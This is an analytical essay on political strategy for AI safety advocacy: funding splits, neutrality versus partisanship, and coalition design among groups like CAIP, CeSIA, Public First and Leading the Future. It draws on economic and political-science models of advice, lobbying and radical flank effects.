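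CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee who wrote about the closure says nobody really knows how much it achieved. The clearest results were three sets of edits that congressional offices accepted into draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office.

The former employee blames both CAIP and its funders. CAIP hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. After talking to people who know the funders, the former employee came to think these mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed to.

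Funders are criticized for holding advocacy to a higher standard than research. A clumsy campaign can turn one party against an issue or lock in a bad law, while a useless research paper only wastes some money. The former employee accepts that this justifies extra caution, but argues that funders are too cautious if dangerous AI may be only five years away. Funders also tend to employ former researchers, who may favor work they recognize. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none specifically for advocacy. Tax rules that favor gifts to charities add to the problem.

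The former employee's best guess is that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million that funders spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. Because some funders keep political grants private, the plausible range is 1% to 15%. A better-known comparison covers only the staff of American AI governance groups. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

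Both estimates come from people who wanted more money for advocacy. They make a reasonable case that the field neglected it, but a low share of funding isn't necessarily too low. CAIP's closure also doesn't show that funders rejected advocacy altogether, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once and Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The former employee wants donors to fund a successor to CAIP and an organization that trains advocates.

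### Political will as the bottleneck

In 2026 the director of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, made a broader version of the same complaint in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The director argues that many useful precautions already exist but governments don't require them. One is screening synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but the law still doesn't require it.

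Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% with today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement to slow AI development. He later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are personal guesses, but they explain why the director thinks further research matters less than getting governments to act.

The director uses "political will" to mean the belief, among the 100 to 1,000 people who most influence AI policy, that the danger is real. These people move from knowing that serious people are worried, to being convinced, to pushing for safety, to pushing for it even when doing so hurts their own interests. The director estimates that most of them have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. A single conversation wouldn't be enough, since even long doorstep conversations with voters moved attitudes by only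 about 0.08 standard deviations in a well-known study. Officials therefore need to hear the message repeatedly, from independent people, and the director would like at least one advocate for every researcher.

This argument supports campaigning less than its title implies. The director sets aside pressure from voters as a separate route and says that super PACs rarely reach the officials who matter. The rest of the argument supports frequent, frank briefings, most of which a neutral adviser could give.

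The director cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, in which advocacy and "policy and governance" ranked among the top priorities for more resources. The respondents were attendees of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, and the published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Each could pick up to three areas that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen.

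The survey shows that this group wanted more work on institutions and less emphasis on technical research. It doesn't show that they wanted less policy research, because "policy and governance" includes much of it. The sample is also narrow. One researcher objected that the invitations favored a particular circle, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. And attendees broadly agreed, in the papers they wrote for the meeting, that the constraint was a shortage of talented people.

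The lobbying figures are better supported. The director reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The numbers come from *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In the European Parliament, industry had 185 of 277 meetings.

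The investigation appeared in November, so it doesn't cover the whole year, and it doesn't cover Washington. Its meeting counts also measure access rather than influence. According to the investigation, Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles of the AI Act, which complicates the idea that industry wins through pressure alone. Advocacy groups could hardly match that because they lacked the staff for detailed drafting, which is close to what policy researchers do.

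### What advocates owe the public

Some advocates think the choice is moral as well as practical. In their view, experts who believe that AI could kill everyone have a duty to tell the public and its representatives so plainly, even if they lose invitations as a result. The originator of ControlAI's plan considers it dishonest to work at a policy organization while holding this belief and not make it abundantly clear. On this view, people have often used "professionalism" as a respectable excuse for avoiding the subject.

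CeSIA's director gives the example of a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for international limits on AI. The submission named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The director admits to similar lapses, such as removing the page about risks from CeSIA's website to make the organization look more institutional.

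Frankness can reduce a group's access to officials. The director acknowledges that officials invite CeSIA partly because it seems like a serious technical organization, and that pure advocacy groups reach a limit in international institutions. But evasion also has a practical drawback, because officials who adopt a recommendation without knowing the real reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

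The duty seems strongest where silence would mislead. An adviser who recommends better cybersecurity because it is worth having anyway needn't bring up extinction in the first meeting, and the director agrees. But an adviser whose proposal makes sense only if AI might escape human control should say so, and one who is asked about extinction should answer honestly. A neutral adviser can meet this duty without campaigning, by publishing an estimate of the danger, explaining it to both parties and endorsing nobody. The argument from candor is therefore a much stronger objection to evasive advice than to neutrality.

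### When campaigns mislead

Campaigners also have a duty to be candid, and critics say they often fail to meet it. Before ControlAI concentrated on superintelligence, it ran a campaign against deepfakes. One critic called the campaign misleading, accused it of cherry-picking statistics and suspected that its real purpose was to slow down AI. The originator of ControlAI's plan denied that the campaign was misleading and pointed to a longer report with the full arguments, but now presents the group's move away from such short campaigns as the right decision.

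The problem is likely to grow with the size of the coalition. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation, and gave the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. Some advocates defend the simplification because they think a campaign should frighten people first and add the caveats once it has their attention. That is hard to reconcile with the duty of candor, since people may act on the frightening message without ever hearing the caveats.

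Careful writers can make the same mistake. CeSIA's director reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover", and took this as evidence that almost nobody raises the gravest risks. The count was accurate but relied on an exact word search. A reader who used an AI model to check every submission found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. The director agreed that the search had been too narrow and added a correction, but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Campaigners who use placards or 30-second advertisements need to check their claims beforehand, because those formats, unlike an online essay, have no room for a correction.

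## The case for dividing the roles among organizations

A single group can't easily advise both parties while campaigning against one party's candidates, but the AI safety field as a whole can do both. If organizations divide the roles, each needs only the reputation that its own work requires. A think tank can brief committee staff while another organization runs advertisements. Others can explain AI risk to conservatives as a matter of national security, or to the left as a matter of corporate power.

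Anton Leicht is the most persistent advocate of dividing the roles among organizations. His case against a mass movement already assumed some such division. He published *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* in 2025 and returned to the subject a year later, when large new donations seemed imminent.

### Leicht's argument for many channels

Employees of the leading AI companies stand to become very rich as those companies go public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht expects many of them to spend the money on AI politics. He thinks they will find only a handful of Washington groups that can use large sums, most of them with similar tactics and allies. New groups take time to build, because politicians distrust newcomers who spend freely but lack a record, experienced staff or tested messages. He therefore wants donors to announce what they would support before they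 have the money, and foundations to start the new groups early enough for the Congress of 2027 and the next presidential primaries.

A small cluster of groups is easy to oppose because opponents can describe its donors and politics in one advertisement and use it against any candidate who accepts the cluster's help. Once one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to attack, since a defeat denies its rival an ally in Congress and a publicity win. Leicht believes that attackers can often cancel out such spending for a fraction of the cost. His example is the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, although Public First spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against him. The example is weak because, by Leicht's own account, the winner had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Leicht also reports that congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position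 on AI at all, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a law.

Politicians also differ in whose help they can accept. Leicht imagines a Republican outside the party's mainstream who would listen to a donor worried about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about AI risk but refuse to meet any group with ties to AI companies. A moderate who likes the technology industry might accept narrow rules for frontier models if the usual advocates of regulation were not involved. A bill that needs 60 Senate votes may need support from all these camps, and each senator has to explain the vote to different constituents. With separate organizations, the camps can agree on the safety provisions while they keep disagreeing about the rest of AI policy.

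Leicht also worries that the field might unite behind the wrong policy. Some donors want companies to keep their most advanced models in-house, and others think gradual public release is the only way to make them safe. Nobody has shown which view is right, so a united campaign could win in Congress and still produce a law that doesn't reduce the danger. He thinks the best-known groups have already committed too heavily to one plan, defending state laws while waiting for a better federal offer. They rejected the Great American AI Act, a draft that paired frontier safety rules with preemption, which would override state laws on the same subject. Leicht admits he liked the draft, which probably affects his view of the groups that opposed it.

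He takes seriously one counterargument, which extends the case for joining the Democrats. The argument is that no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion, so safety donors should join the existing coalition and put all their support behind one committee with one strategy.

Leicht replies that this overrates what additional money can do. Getting a politician to care about AI safety is fairly cheap, because once a message works and the politician has reason to stick to it, more money adds little. Getting that politician elected is very expensive and often fails. He would rather spend money on persuading politicians in every camp than on electing them in only one.

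This reply is more convincing for the years before a vote than for the vote itself. Passing a bill takes a majority, which scattered sympathizers don't provide, and a coalition that bargains as one can refuse a weak bill. If six safety groups want six different bills, a senator can choose the least demanding one and still claim a safety group's approval. Leicht accepts that his plan would cause fights among safety groups. He also accepts that funders would lose control, because good political operatives make their own tactical decisions, but he thinks the plan is worth these drawbacks.

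### Two networks with an arm in each party

Public First already divides its work by party, though within one network. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Brad Carson leads the Democratic committee and Chris Stewart the Republican one. Citation Needed also reports that Leading the Future copied its similar design from Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, and that the two share a strategist.

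| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Committee for Republicans | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |
| Lead committee | Public First PAC | Leading the Future |
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Leaders | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Against, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | For |

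When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it said that Public First Action would support transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, in addition to the position on preemption. The company added that these policies "aren't partisan". The network's early advertisements show how one agenda can suit a particular party. According to The Spokesman-Review, the ads for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, were to feature her work on children's online safety, and those for Senator Pete Ricketts were to promote his support for keeping AI chips from China. A Republican voter could like both without having heard of AI safety as a cause.

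The election money comes largely from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's own $40 million can't go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the lead committee, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Four other Anthropic employees each gave between $250,000 and just under $1 million. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs by an early round of filings came from people whose names are not public.

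Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its nonprofit doesn't disclose donors, but it mainly runs issue advertisements (Axios, 2025, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*). The group that campaigns for corporate transparency therefore discloses less about its election money than its opponent does.

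Public First and Leading the Future are neutral about party in their aims but far from neutral about policy. They back candidates in both parties and choose them by their views, whereas a company that only wants access after the election might give to whoever seems likely to win and ask few questions about policy. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, describes the strategy as giving politicians an incentive to take the donors' side, without having to persuade voters that the policy is right. To give politicians in both parties this incentive, a network has to be able to help and hurt candidates in both. Backing both parties also gives the networks some insurance against a change of government, but insurance alone wouldn't explain why they choose candidates by their views.

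Public First's spending shows how hard it is to judge such a network from its totals. In a tally of $23.3 million across 14 races, Citation Needed found that 67% went to support Democrats and 28% to support Republicans. But more than half of the total went to support one Democrat, Bores. Excluding that money, the network spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. It spent nothing against Democrats and about $840,000 against Republicans, most of it in a Florida district where it was supporting another Republican.

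Party loyalists may not accept this kind of balance anyway. Leading the Future kept its two party committees almost equally funded, with about $5 million each at the end of 2025, according to NOTUS. Gizmodo reported that the network's support for both parties displeased the White House, even though the network and the administration want much the same AI policy. A reader of Transformer's article accused Public First of funding Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety, and of alienating potential allies on the left by spending in divisive primaries.

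### Which other causes to take up

Organizations that speak to one political camp will feel pressure to adopt that camp's other causes. The story of the astronomer who warns about an asteroid and also campaigns for zoning reform comes with the rule that people who work on AI safety should take political sides only where their central aim requires it. The rule allows them to take sides on many issues, including licensing, treaties and controls on the computing power that AI developers use. It excludes even correct opinions on immigration, feminism, housing and the Middle East.

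Supporters of the rule argue that everyone in the field depends on the same credibility with people who disagree with them. If a researcher posts about immigration, those people may become less willing to listen to colleagues who never mentioned it. Supporters point to climate advocacy, which began with an appeal to everyone's future. Industries with profits at stake spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists who campaigned on many other issues made that easier.

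Some readers answered that the history is more mixed. One noted that almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor action on climate change, and suspected that AI safety might split nationalists from internationalists instead. Another offered Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, as a counterexample. Stallman posts about everything from foreign politics to terminology, yet nobody doubts that he takes climate change seriously. The rule's proponent replied that each unrelated opinion still drives some people away and gains nothing for the main cause.

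A harder objection is that people disagree about what the central aim requires. The reader who wanted the field to join the left thinks AI is most likely to kill everyone by first giving a few people dictatorial power, so for that reader, opposing concentrated power is part of AI safety. The proponent answered that much of the left regards AI as a scam, while Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have taken the risks seriously. That is a reasonable point about allies, but it doesn't settle whether concentrated power belongs on the agenda. People with different ideas of how AI could go wrong will apply the rule differently, so it works best for excluding opinions that nobody connects to AI.

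The rule also conflicts somewhat with Leicht's plan. A group that hopes to win over left-wing populists may have to talk about wages and corporate power, and a group on the right may have to talk about China. Each of these appeals does some harm to the other safety groups if they all share one reputation, but the harm stays mostly with the group that made the appeal if audiences judge the groups separately.

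### Whether audiences see separate organizations

Funding is the easiest link for an outsider to find. Coefficient Giving has supported CSET, GovAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht describes as connected to Public First. A suspicious Senate aide can connect a research center to election advertisements in a few steps, even if the center has never endorsed anyone. These links don't show that the funder directs any of this work or that its grants paid for advertisements. But Leicht earlier reported that Trump administration officials dismissed input they could trace to the field's main donors, which suggests that some readers don't look for such proof.

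Shared staff also make separate groups look like one. A strategist works for both Leading the Future and Fairshake, which gives observers a reason to treat AI and crypto money as one project. Observers may draw a similar conclusion about safety groups that recruit from the same few research centers and fellowships.

Leicht's plan could even make this worse, since employees of a few AI companies would fund most of the new groups. He expects real public disagreement among the groups to make them look less like parts of one influence campaign. That seems right if they disagree about something visible, such as whether to accept preemption. Separate names and logos would help much less, especially once an opponent publishes their donor list.

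### How radical groups affect moderate ones

Social scientists have studied a version of this problem in protest movements. They use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. The effect can be positive, if the extreme groups make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the extreme groups' bad reputation spreads to the moderates.

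*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested the effect with 2,772 people. In the larger one, 1,656 participants read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers separately varied whether the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or end all fossil fuel use within one. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group. Average support for the moderates was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 69.3 among the rest. The radical demands made no significant difference, and the effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

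A gain of four points is small, and the finding about demands limits its use for AI. PauseAI's demand for a halt is radical, but the group pursues it through lobbying and peaceful protest. These results suggest that its demands alone would neither help nor hurt a think tank that asks for testing rules. Violence in the name of AI safety could hurt such a think tank. Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of the research, which the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarizes, found that radicals can help or harm moderates and concluded that harm is more likely when radicals use violence.

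Participants in these experiments also had no reason to think that the two groups worked together. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are one organization. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, tested something close to this. Radical climate activists raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them. An AI think tank that wants the same benefit may therefore have to criticize campaigners in public, which is awkward when the two share a funder.

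The benefit isn't fully reliable even when the groups are clearly distinct. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) found it in a study of protests over university catering. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated that study with 127 people and found that support for the moderates hardly changed, though the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect.

Evidence from real protests is less encouraging for groups that need support from both parties. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,376 German news articles and about 225,000 reader comments. It compared Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorized marches, with Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten recent articles about Last Generation, the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays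 for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. The gains on the left didn't last. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, and the researchers couldn't rule out other causes. Still, the pattern suggests that a disruptive AI campaign could help moderate groups with one party's supporters while hurting them with the other's.

All these studies measure public opinion, whereas a neutral adviser mainly needs the trust of officials. *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* (Simpson and Grandy, 2024) describes a study that comes closer to this by looking at how officials acted. In it, Jake Grandy and Shon Hiatt examined nearly 800 American applications for hydroelectric licenses between 1987 and 2019. Where regulators had wide discretion, a mix of radical and moderate opponents slowed licensing by 90%, or 1,526 days. Where the law left regulators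 little discretion, the same mix sped licensing up by 33%. Moderates did better alone in those cases, because officials had to answer their formal objections. Grandy and Hiatt think officials with little discretion can deflect radical protest by blaming the rules.

American officials have wide discretion over frontier AI because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on it. It is far from certain that the hydroelectric result applies to AI, but if it does, vocal campaigners may help quiet advisers more today than they would after Congress wrote detailed rules.

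## How advice influences legislators: persuading doubters or equipping allies

How much a group gives up by taking sides depends partly on whether it is advising undecided legislators or those who already support a bill. A reputation for neutrality matters a lot when the group is trying to persuade an undecided legislator, who has to judge whether the adviser is being honest. Legislators who already support the bill need facts, draft text and arguments to help pass it. They mainly need this work to be accurate, and may not care whom the group has endorsed.

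### Advice that changes minds

The standard model of advice from someone with an agenda comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, an adviser knows something that the decision maker doesn't, and wants a somewhat different decision. The decision maker knows that their aims differ and allows for it.

Suppose the right strictness for an AI testing rule could be any number from 0 to 100. The adviser knows the number, while the legislator considers all of them equally likely. The adviser also wants a rule 10 points stricter than the legislator would choose with the same knowledge. If the legislator believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each, so the legislator can't believe them. But the adviser can still credibly report whether the number is above or below 30. The legislator then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When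 the true number is 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser prefers 15 when the number is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. If the two disagreed by only 1 point, the adviser could credibly report which of seven ranges contained the number. If they disagreed by 25 points or more, the legislator would learn nothing from the adviser.

In this model the adviser's aims have to be close to the legislator's, but the adviser doesn't have to be neutral. A Republican senator may learn more from a Republican group that wants almost the same rule than from a neutral institute that wants a much stricter one. The institute's advantage is that it can be fairly close to many legislators in both parties.

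In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may even prefer a biased adviser. In a hypothetical example, a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and can consult either a neutral adviser or an advocate who likes nearly every bill of this kind.

| | Neutral adviser | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good bills endorsed | 80% | 100% |
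| Share of bad bills endorsed | 20% | 90% |
| Chance the bill is good after an endorsement | 80% | 53% |
| Chance the bill is good after opposition | 20% | 0% |

Suppose there are 100 good bills and 100 bad ones. The neutral adviser endorses 80 good bills and 20 bad ones, so a bill it endorses has an 80% chance of being good. The advocate endorses all 100 good bills and 90 bad ones, so its endorsement raises the chance only from 50% to about 53%. But the advocate opposes only the other 10 bad bills, so its opposition is conclusive evidence that a bill is bad.

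An undecided legislator should listen to the neutral adviser, whose advice leads to the right vote on 160 of the 200 bills, compared with 110 for the advocate's. A legislator who starts out 85% sure that the bill is good should listen to the advocate instead, because only the advocate's opposition could change the vote. If the neutral adviser opposes the bill, this legislator is still about 59% sure that it is good and votes for it anyway.

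Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and found that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader in a way that a neutral adviser can't. For AI policy, this suggests that someone who nearly always opposes regulation may be best placed to persuade a legislator who distrusts it. Such a legislator would pay attention if a free-market group endorsed an AI testing bill.

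An advocate's opposition is less informative if the advocate sometimes opposes good bills while holding out for better ones. Leicht accuses the best-known safety groups of doing this with the Great American AI Act. If the advocate in the example also opposed 5 of the 100 good bills, a bill it opposed would have a one in three chance of being good.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) concludes that the best adviser disagrees with the decision maker at least a little. According to the paper, an adviser with a different opinion has more reason to look for evidence but reveals less of what it finds.

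Legislators don't know an adviser's exact bias, and this uncertainty can distort the advice of even unbiased advisers. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, tested this in a laboratory. An expert knew which of two options was better for a decision maker, who could also reject both. When decision makers knew that the expert earned more from one option, they partly discounted recommendations for it. When they were unsure whether the expert had this bias, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts tended to recommend the option that a biased expert would not favor, even when it was worse, because decision makers were more likely to accept that recommendation. The decision makers did not seem to allow enough for this.

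A neutral AI group faces a similar temptation. If officials suspect that every AI safety researcher wants heavy regulation, the group's researchers can seem more balanced by understating the case for a strict rule, but officials then get worse advice. An advocacy group that states its aims openly at least lets officials correct for its bias.

### Whether briefings change positions

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments testing whether expert information changes legislators' positions. The researchers worked with real lobbyists on pending legislation in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

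The most informative experiment took place in a southern state and covered 16 bills to help veterans. An advocate, himself a disabled veteran, briefed randomly chosen legislators in their offices. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to others. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills when they received no briefing, 13.5% when the advocate briefed them and 26.7% when the staffer did. The bills assigned to the staffer happened to differ from the rest. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points. The advocate's briefings had no significant effect.

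In the other three experiments, all in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent research summaries to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support. The summaries made no measurable difference, but hardly any legislators tweeted in any group, so these were weaker tests.

The result for the staffer supports the persuasion model, since the same facts had more effect when they came from a nonpartisan source. Jacobsen found that voters also respond most strongly to nonpartisan analysis. But the staffer had the advantage of working inside the legislature, which an outside think tank lacks even if it is neutral. Bills for veterans are also much less contentious than rules for AI companies.

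### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists concentrate on their strongest supporters in the legislature. If they mainly wanted to change minds, they would spend most of their time with undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff (2006) tried to explain this pattern in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They doubted that groups were simply buying votes, partly because the apparent prices were too low. In Thomas Stratmann's analysis, farm groups seemed to win votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more. Legislators also welcome groups that have no campaign money to offer, such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

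Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts with legislators' lack of time. To influence a bill, a legislator has to draft amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues, with a small staff and many other issues to follow. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and can offer research, draft legislative text and information about how other legislators are likely to vote. This help, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, makes it easier for legislators to act on their existing opinions without changing them.

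A group that helps a legislator can't be sure the help will go to its own issue. If it writes a speech on AI that a senator had already decided to give, the senator's aides save a day and may spend it on farm policy. If it brings the senator a good idea for an amendment, an aide has to work out the details and build support, so the office spends more time on AI and less on other subjects. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which the recipient can use only by contributing too. They think most lobbying works this way.

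The theory predicts that groups will lobby their strongest allies most, undecided legislators seldom and opponents not at all. Among equally committed allies, groups will prefer those who can get the most done, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. *Seeking friends and influencers* (Alemán and Dockendorff, 2024) reports that official records of lobbying meetings in Chile's congress fit these predictions. Both business and labor groups strongly preferred allies, and they met more often with legislators in influential positions. But as Alemán and Dockendorff point out, some newer theories of persuasion also predict that groups will lobby allies, so records of meetings can't settle which theory is right. The results from the state legislatures don't settle it either, because Camp and colleagues measured whether legislators took a public position, while a subsidy mainly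 increases the work that supporters do.

The subsidy theory implies that policy neutrality is less valuable to AI policy groups. A senator who wants mandatory testing has no reason to object if the group helping with the bill wants it too. The shared goal makes the help easier to trust, because the group gains nothing by misleading an ally. Accuracy still matters, since a mistake in the group's memo could embarrass the senator in a hearing. The Center for AI Policy campaigned openly for licensing, yet its clearest successes were edits that congressional offices accepted into draft bills.

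The theory supports issue advocacy much more than electoral advocacy. Groups with no money for elections can still get access, and Hall and Deardorff suspect that contributions do little by themselves to make legislators work harder on an issue. Contributions may help a group get a call returned, or confirm that it shares the legislator's aims. Party neutrality can also remain valuable. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory tests together, and a group that campaigns against Republicans may find it harder to help Hawley.

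Trust also matters when an ally tries to win over colleagues. A senator who passes a group's report to an undecided Republican will probably have to say who wrote it. Hall and Deardorff expect groups to supply allies with vote counts and information about wavering colleagues, so part of the subsidy helps allies persuade others. A neutral report is more useful for this than a campaign leaflet, even if the ally would trust either.

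Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds directly only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Many members of Congress probably have weak preferences about frontier AI, but votes on it are rare. A group may therefore spend years equipping its allies and then need the trust of undecided legislators for a few weeks before a vote. If it has spent those years attacking their party, it can't repair its reputation with them in time.

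Public campaigns affect legislators differently depending on their existing views. Hall and Deardorff imagine a campaign that tells parents how air pollution harms children with asthma. A legislator who already favors cleaner air will work harder for it, because more voters will give credit for progress. An opponent may not change sides but may do less to weaken the rules, to avoid blame. A legislator in the middle may switch sides. An AI campaign could similarly help even if it changed no votes, by making allies more active and opponents less so.

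### How opponents can damage an honest group

A group can follow its rules on neutrality and still lose its reputation. In a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, Frederick Seitz, a physicist who chaired a think tank opposed to climate regulation, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of altering an international report to deceive policymakers. Santer had only edited a chapter in response to reviewers. Forty other scientists signed a reply with him, but the newspaper cut it heavily and removed their names, so Santer seemed to be defending himself alone.

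Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020) use this case in *Merchants of doubt* to introduce a model of such attacks. In the model, a group knows whether a problem is serious. A moderate group asks for regulation only if it is, while a radical group always asks. The policymaker can't be sure which kind of group is asking and, because making policy takes effort, acts only when confident enough that the problem is serious. A company that wants to avoid regulation wouldn't be believed if it simply called the group radical, but it can pay for a slanted investigation and commit to publishing the result.

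In the worked example, the policymaker starts with a 10% suspicion that the group is radical. The investigation always labels a radical group "radical", but it also gives that label to a moderate group half the time. It therefore reports "radical" in 55% of cases. The policymaker knows about the slant and discounts the report, but suspicion still rises to about 18%. In the other 45% of cases, the investigation clears the group and suspicion falls to zero.

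Such a small rise in suspicion can be enough to stop a law. In an invented example, the policymaker initially sees a 20% chance that the problem is serious and will act only if at least 65% sure. If suspicion is at 10%, the group's call for regulation raises the policymaker's confidence to 71%, and the policymaker acts. If it is at 18%, confidence reaches only 58%, and the company avoids regulation.

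The attack is worthwhile only because making policy takes effort. It takes a lot of effort in Congress, where most bills need 60 Senate votes and every legislator has other priorities. In the model, the policymaker even benefits from the doubt, because it spares them that effort. A senator who would rather avoid AI policy may likewise welcome a report that the experts are activists.

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon conclude that attacks are most worthwhile against groups that policymakers trust, because other groups can't bring about strict regulation anyway. A good reputation therefore attracts attacks, but their formulas imply that it also protects against them. With the figures above, a company that designed its investigation as effectively as possible could block action 74% of the time when the group starts at 10% suspicion, but only 15% of the time when it starts at 2%. An endorsement that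 raises suspicion before any attack makes it easier for the company to block action.

A company can also fund a rival think tank whose bias is hard to judge, such as one that employs both respected scholars and ideologues. When the two organizations disagree, the policymaker may not know which to believe and may do nothing. This tactic sometimes works as well as the investigation, and sometimes less well. An AI safety group can't prevent either tactic, but it can avoid giving opponents true stories to use against it.

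### When siding with one party pays

A group considering partisan alignment also has to consider how often its party will govern. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a neutral group has a 10% chance of getting its policy adopted under either party. An aligned group has a 25% chance when its ally governs and a 1% chance otherwise. If the ally has an even chance of governing, the aligned group's overall chance is 13%, compared with 10% for the neutral group. Alignment gives the better chance whenever the ally's probability of governing is above 37.5%.

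This calculation assumes that the governing party can act alone. If every bill needs both parties, the aligned group may have only its 1% chance whoever governs, and neutrality is then much the better strategy. Most situations fall in between, because a president can issue some orders without Congress but can't pass a lasting law that way. If the governing party can act alone on half of the group's opportunities, and the aligned group has a 1% chance on the rest, the ally needs a 75% chance of governing before alignment becomes the better strategy. If the party can act alone on fewer than 37.5% of the opportunities, neutrality is better even if the ally is certain to govern. When different parties control the White House and a chamber of Congress, there are fewer opportunities to act alone, which favors neutrality.

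The figures also rest on the assumption that all successes are equally valuable. If the next government is likely to repeal a one-party law, and the group values it half as much as a lasting one, the ally needs a 79% chance of governing even when it can act alone. If alignment produces a law twice as valuable as anything a neutral group could win, a 17% chance is enough. Estimates of how strict a law needs to be therefore matter as much as election forecasts.

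The comparison changes again for a funder who can support two groups. If each group aligned with a different party and their chances of success were independent, at least one would succeed about 26% of the time whichever party governed, compared with 19% for two neutral groups. This is a numerical version of Leicht's case for separate organizations. It fails if politicians treat the two groups as one, and it assumes that the governing party can act alone.

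### The value of waiting

Because neutrality is easier to give up than to regain, a neutral group has a reason to wait when an election is near. In the example above, a group that aligns before an evenly matched election has a 13% chance in the following term. If it waits and joins the winner, its chance could be as high as 25%. Parties tend to reward early supporters, so a latecomer would probably get less, but waiting is still better if the winner gives it more than a 13% chance. Otherwise, the group can stay neutral and keep its 10% chance.

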